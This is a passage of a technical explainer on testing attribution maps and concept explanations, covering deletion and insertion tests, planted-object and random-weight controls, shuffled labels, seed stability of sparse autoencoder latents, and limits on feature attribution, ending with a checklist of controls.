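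Their analysis covers models that predict an outcome, but a concept score is also a single number, so the same choice of test arises. Someone who captions a map "the encoder needs these pixels to detect a smile" should run a deletion test, and someone who writes "these pixels are enough for a high smile score" should run an insertion test. If the caption gives the size of each pixel's effect, a ranking test is not sufficient, and one should compare the predicted changes in the score with the measured ones.

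### Faithfulness of explanations built from concepts

Many explanations also cover how concepts affect the model's output, for example that a classifier recognised a car by its wheels and windows. Kumar and Ahuja found that every method they reviewed for discovering such concepts had its own measure of faithfulness, and that nobody had compared these measures. Their proposed measure, SURF, multiplies each concept's activation by its stated importance, adds up the results for each class, and checks how closely these sums match all of the classifier's class scores.

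To test the measures, they made three explanations whose order of quality they knew. The first was perfect because it copied the weights of the classifier's final layer. The second had the right concepts but random importances, and the third had random concepts and random importances. An earlier measure, from a method called ICE, gave the first two the same flawless result because it doesn't take importances into account. Another measure, from ConceptSHAP, trains a small network to reconstruct the classifier's internal representation from the concepts. With one training setting, the resulting predictions matched the classifier's top class for 9% of images with the perfect explanation and 98% with the completely random one.

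SURF ranked the three explanations correctly. One of its two error measures, the share of probability placed on the wrong classes, was 0 for the perfect explanation, 0.862 with random importances and 0.883 when everything was random. Sparse autoencoders had the lowest error, 0.195, of seven existing methods tested on photographs of objects. Their explanations matched the classifier's top class for 99.2% of images, so a measure that compared only the top class would have missed most of the error.

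SURF's success on its own check is weaker evidence than it seems, because its formula has the same form as the final layer that Kumar and Ahuja used as the perfect explanation. They had already argued that deletion tests are unreliable and left them out of the comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how those tests would have done. SURF also works only at a classifier's final layer, where the class scores are weighted sums of the representation. A concept score is a weighted sum of latent variables too, but a saliency map has to explain the earlier, non-linear mapping from pixels to latent variables.

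## Controls with a known answer

We have no correct map of the smile in a real photograph to compare an attribution map with, but we can build cases where part of the answer is known in advance. For example, we can paste an object into the photographs and check whether the attribution map highlights it, or replace the concept vector with a meaningless one and check whether the map changes.

### Squares pasted into faces

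Brocki and Chung pasted blue squares into 10,000 photographs and retrained their face VAE on data that included these images. They treated "has a blue square" as a concept, just like "smiling", and repeated the test with black squares. For each colour, they computed the concept scores of 20,000 images, half of which had a square.

The scores were clearly higher for images with a square, whichever colour it was. The face almost vanished from both maps, but the blue square stood out, while only parts of the black square's edges lit up. On its own, the black square's map could have meant that the encoder ignores black squares. The scores rule this out, so Brocki and Chung blamed the calculation of the gradients, without explaining how it fails.

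Activations near zero are one possible cause. All three rules for passing a gradient back (plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Rectified Gradient) block it at units whose activation is zero, and Rectified Gradient also blocks it at units with small activations. Inside a black square, the filters of the encoder's first layer receive only zeros, so their outputs depend only on constants from batch normalisation. A negative constant turns the unit off, which blocks the gradient, but a unit with a positive constant can still pass it on. Under these rules, the interior can therefore be dark but doesn't have to be.

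A more likely cause is the multiplication by pixel values that spoiled the maps of dark eyeglasses. In their 2020 paper, Brocki and Chung put black boxes into half of 4,000 photographs of everyday objects and trained a small classifier that detected them with 99.8% accuracy. Rectified Gradient gave every pixel inside the boxes a score of exactly zero, but the boxes stood out when the multiplication was removed. Applying this explanation to the squares in the VAE is an inference, because they did not repeat that experiment.

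To test which of the two causes is responsible, one could subtract 1 from every pixel value, so that white becomes 0, and adjust the first layer to keep the encoder's outputs the same. The activations inside the network would not change, so if they were the cause, the black square would stay dark. If the multiplication were the cause, the black square would appear and white objects would fade.

The map may also have been partly right, because an encoder can detect a black square by its outline without using the interior.

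### Why a known object does not fix the right map

Suppose the square is always in the same place and covers 20 by 20 pixels. One encoder could read a single pixel of it, and another could average all 400. Both give the same score to every image with a square, but the gradient is 1 at one pixel for the first encoder and 1/400 at each of the square's pixels for the second.

The experiment does show which pixels can't matter for detecting the square. If the square's position is random and unrelated to the rest of the photograph, pixels far from the square carry no information about it. Pixels just outside it do, because an edge is a contrast between two sides. The comparison should therefore allow a small margin around the square. A random position also prevents the encoder from responding to a missing mouth instead of the square, as it could if the square always covered the mouth.

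One can then measure the share of the total absolute attribution that falls on the square. In an image of 128 by 128 pixels, a 20 by 20 square covers 2.4% of the area, so a share near 2.4% means the map has missed the square. Several colours are worth trying, including black, white and the grey that the model represents as 0.

Fully synthetic images such as dSprites, where each shape's exact position and size are known, have the same limitation. Knowing how a factor changes the image gives the pattern, in the sense used earlier for the mouth and forehead, but the encoder may use a different filter. Knowing the correct gradient as well requires choosing the encoder's weights by hand, as in the toy encoder with three inputs. However, a method that works on such a simple network may still fail on a trained one.

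### Replacing the encoder's weights with random numbers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a saliency map depends on what a classifier has learned. In one test, they replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained the classifier on shuffled labels. Some methods failed, including Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed when the upper layers were random.

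Nie, Zhang and Patel proved in the same year that Guided Backpropagation partly recovers the input image. A network with one layer of random units shows how. Let the score be

S = Σⱼ vⱼ relu(wⱼ · x),

where the weights wⱼ and vⱼ are random and equally likely to be positive or negative. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the units with wⱼ · x > 0 and vⱼ > 0, and adds up vⱼwⱼ. All the weight vectors that remain point more towards x than away from it. Their other components tend to cancel, so the sum comes out roughly proportional to x, the image itself. The plain gradient also includes units with negative vⱼ, which on average subtract as much as the others add, so no image appears. If v is a concept vector, Guided Backpropagation would draw much the same picture for "smiling" as for "wearing hat" in such a network.

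Brocki and Chung argue that the threshold in Rectified Gradient prevents this recovery. But multiplying the gradient by the pixel values can still bring the image back, which they suggest is why some maps seem to survive randomisation. Even if the gradient is pure noise, the product is zero wherever the photograph is black, so outlines of bright objects remain visible.

When randomising the encoder, one also has to decide what to do with the concept vector. If we keep the old vector, the score loses its meaning and the map should change completely. If we compute a new vector from the random encoder's outputs, the map may still look sensible. As in the olfactory bulb example, the gradient for a linear encoder z = Wx is WᵀW times the average picture behind the concept, which here is the average smiling face minus the average non-smiling face. If the entries of W are independent with mean zero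 and equal variance, the gradient is on average proportional to this difference, which in aligned photographs is probably largest around the mouth. So a smile map centred on the mouth does not prove that the VAE has learned anything about smiles, and one should compare it with the map from a random encoder.

Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, uses random weights as a control for networks that plan delivery routes by choosing one customer at a time. Altering the customer with the highest attribution changed the choice in 47% of steps for a standard attention encoder, and in 27% when its weights were random. For a graph-based encoder, the figures were 49% and 12%. Afifi concludes that part of the attention encoder's saliency comes from its architecture. Another possible explanation is that a random network barely prefers one customer over another, so any disturbance changes its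 choice. The same alteration lowered the log-probability of the chosen customer by 6.18 in the trained attention networks but only 0.01 in the random ones. Comparing the attribution maps of the trained and random networks directly, as Adebayo and colleagues did, avoids this ambiguity.

### Random directions and shuffled labels

We can also keep the trained encoder and replace the smile vector with random directions of the same length, computing a map for each. Averaged over many directions, the squared gradient at a pixel is proportional to the sum of the squared gradients of all 400 latent variables at that pixel. These maps therefore show where the encoder is sensitive in general. A smile map that looks just like them contains no information specific to smiling.

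Shuffling the labels is a stricter control because it changes only the meaning of the concept. One assigns "smiling" to faces at random and computes the difference of means as before. Any difference is due to chance, as with COCOA when the model has learned nothing that distinguishes the corpus. If the real labels separate new faces no better than the shuffled ones, there is no usable concept vector to explain.

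To check individual pixels, one can turn this into a permutation test:

1. Shuffle the labels, compute the concept vector and rescale it to the length of the real one.
2. Make the map for the photograph and record its largest absolute value.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. In the real map, keep only the values that exceed the recorded maximum from 95% of the shuffles.

The rescaling matters because a longer vector gives larger gradients everywhere. Using the maximum also matters, because a separate 5% threshold for each of the 49,152 colour values would let about 2,500 of them through by chance.

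Shuffling the labels cannot reveal a correlated attribute. If the "smiling" vector also encodes an open mouth, shuffling removes both from the vector, so the real map passes the test even though it mixes the two.

### Training again with another seed

Training a VAE with a different random seed may produce a different model. Latent variable 17 need not mean the same thing in two such VAEs, but one can compute the smile vector in each from the same labels and compare the attribution maps for the same photograph. If the maps differ, either the attribution is unreliable or the two encoders use different pixels, in which case both maps can be correct. Before retraining, it helps to recompute the smile vector for the same encoder from a new sample of labelled faces, to see how much of the difference comes from the vector.

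Agreement also depends on the level of detail. Afifi trained each type of routing network four times. The customer with the highest attribution was the same in about half of the comparisons, far more than chance would give with 50 customers. The most important kind of constraint, such as vehicle capacity or time windows, was the same in 63% to 99% of them. Similarly, a claim like "the mouth region matters" may hold across seeds even when a ranking of single pixels does not.

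With SAEs, the concepts may change from one training run to another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They then paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder vectors, and if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both.

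42% of the latents were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on the much larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with more latents. An older design that penalises the sum of the activations was more stable than TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active.

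Latents without a partner could still be meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (0.865 on a scale up to 1). The most similar latent in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. So a clear description does not show that another training run would find the same latent.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) followed this up with 96 SAEs for GPT-2. Most latents reappeared either in nearly all the other SAEs or in almost none, and the average reappearance rate was 75%. This is not directly comparable with the 42%, because the model and the number of latents differ and they compared only decoder vectors. The unstable latents mattered little individually. Because these latents were active less often, the researchers removed four times as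 many of them as of the stable ones, but this still damaged the reconstruction much less than removing the stable ones did.

Together, though, the unstable latents covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE has latents along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has latents along

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

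The directions within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets describe every point in the space equally well. But the highest cosine similarity between a latent of one SAE and a latent of the other is 0.67, so the two SAEs share no latents under the 0.7 threshold.

This suggests explaining unstable latents together rather than one at a time. One can project the activation onto the space they span and attribute the squared length of that projection to the inputs. The squared length is the same whichever set of directions an SAE uses to span the space.

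### SAEs against random baselines

An SAE latent can have a plausible description even if the SAE has learned little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this first on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each example by adding an average of 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time, to match the data.

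When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which chooses the active latents across a whole batch of examples, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as they seem to be in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the true directions.

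For real activations, from the language model Gemma-2-2B, nobody knows the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues instead trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random:

- In the frozen decoder, the direction of every latent stays random and the encoder learns as usual.
- In the frozen encoder, the vector that determines when a latent is active stays random.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

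These versions should do badly on any evaluation that measures whether an SAE has learned meaningful latents. The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds. Probing predicts a concept, such as a review's sentiment, from a single latent, and a score of 0.5 is chance. Editing checks whether changing latents can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

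| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

They also had a language model describe each latent and tested how well the description predicted where the latent is active. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

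Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but this is true only if one picks the best baseline for each measure. The soft-frozen decoder does well on editing but falls short on probing, and the frozen decoder does the reverse. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds, a difference that is not significant may still be real.

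The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f a true direction at right angles to it. The vector 0.8r + 0.6f stays within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f, so training could move many latents substantially closer to true directions. The fully frozen versions are a cleaner control, and they did worse on most measures, though often not by much. With 73,728 latents to choose from, one may well track a given concept by chance.

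Heap and colleagues, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs for random and trained Pythia models scored similarly on interpretability and reconstruction. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers consider the result valid but partly due to the automatic scoring. A likely reason for the similar scores is that even a random model gives each token its own vector, so some SAE latents are active on just one word, and those are the easiest to describe. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract the latents are, which would help to distinguish a latent for the word "ice" from one for cold weather.

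Using several scores at once may not solve the problem. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the automatic description test to image models and checked it in a user study. The usual interpretability measures for image SAEs did not correlate with this test or with each other.

We can still attribute an SAE latent to its inputs. A latent from a frozen encoder is active for definite reasons, and a correct attribution map would show them. But the latent would be arbitrary even if the map were accurate, so one has to test the map's accuracy separately from whether the latent is arbitrary.

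### A limit that no control removes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some conclusions do not follow from certain attributions at all. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A small example shows the main idea. Suppose a concept score depends on one pixel, with the value 0 in the baseline and 2 in the photograph. Compare two encoders:

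- Encoder A has the score x/2.
- Encoder B has the score 2x up to x = 1, and 3 − x after that.

Both scores go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph, so by completeness the attribution is 1 in both cases. But slightly brightening the pixel raises A's score and lowers B's.

The same can happen with many pixels. The difference B − A is zero at both the baseline and the photograph, so Integrated Gradients and SHAP with this baseline give it no attribution. Both methods are linear, so adding B − A to any concept score leaves the whole attribution map unchanged, although the score may now respond to the pixel in the opposite way.

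The theorem covers any rule that uses attributions to answer a yes-or-no question about the model, such as "does brightening this pixel raise the score?" It assumes that the model could be any function from a flexible class, a condition neural networks easily meet, and that the question is about the model's behaviour near the input while the baseline lies further away. Under these conditions, the rule's guaranteed rates of correct yeses and correct noes add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

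The theorem describes a worst case. Trained encoders may rarely behave like B, in which case the attributions could be informative in practice, but showing this requires evidence from the encoder in question. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which by definition gives the right answer for very small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model directly. In the example, computing the score at 1.9 and 2.1 is enough to tell A from B.

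### Checklist

| Control | What failing it shows | What passing it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Planted object | If the scores detect the object but the map misses it, the attribution is at fault or the encoder uses only part of the object | That the map is right for other colours or for subtler concepts |
| Synthetic data with known directions | The method can miss the true directions even when it reconstructs the data well | That it finds them in real data |
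| Random encoder, old concept vector | If the map hardly changes, it reflects the image or the architecture | That the map is correct |
| Random encoder, new concept vector | If the map looks the same, the labels and the photographs are enough to produce it | That the encoder uses the highlighted pixels |
| Random directions | If their maps look like the concept's, the map shows only general sensitivity | That the concept vector stands for one concept |
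| Shuffled labels | If real labels separate new examples no better, there is no usable concept vector | That the vector is free of correlated attributes |
| Another seed | The map or the SAE latent is specific to one training run, though it may be correct for that run | That the explanation is right, since both runs can share an error |
| Frozen SAE or random language model | If it scores as well as the trained one, the score is no evidence of learned concepts | That the SAE latents are the units the model uses |
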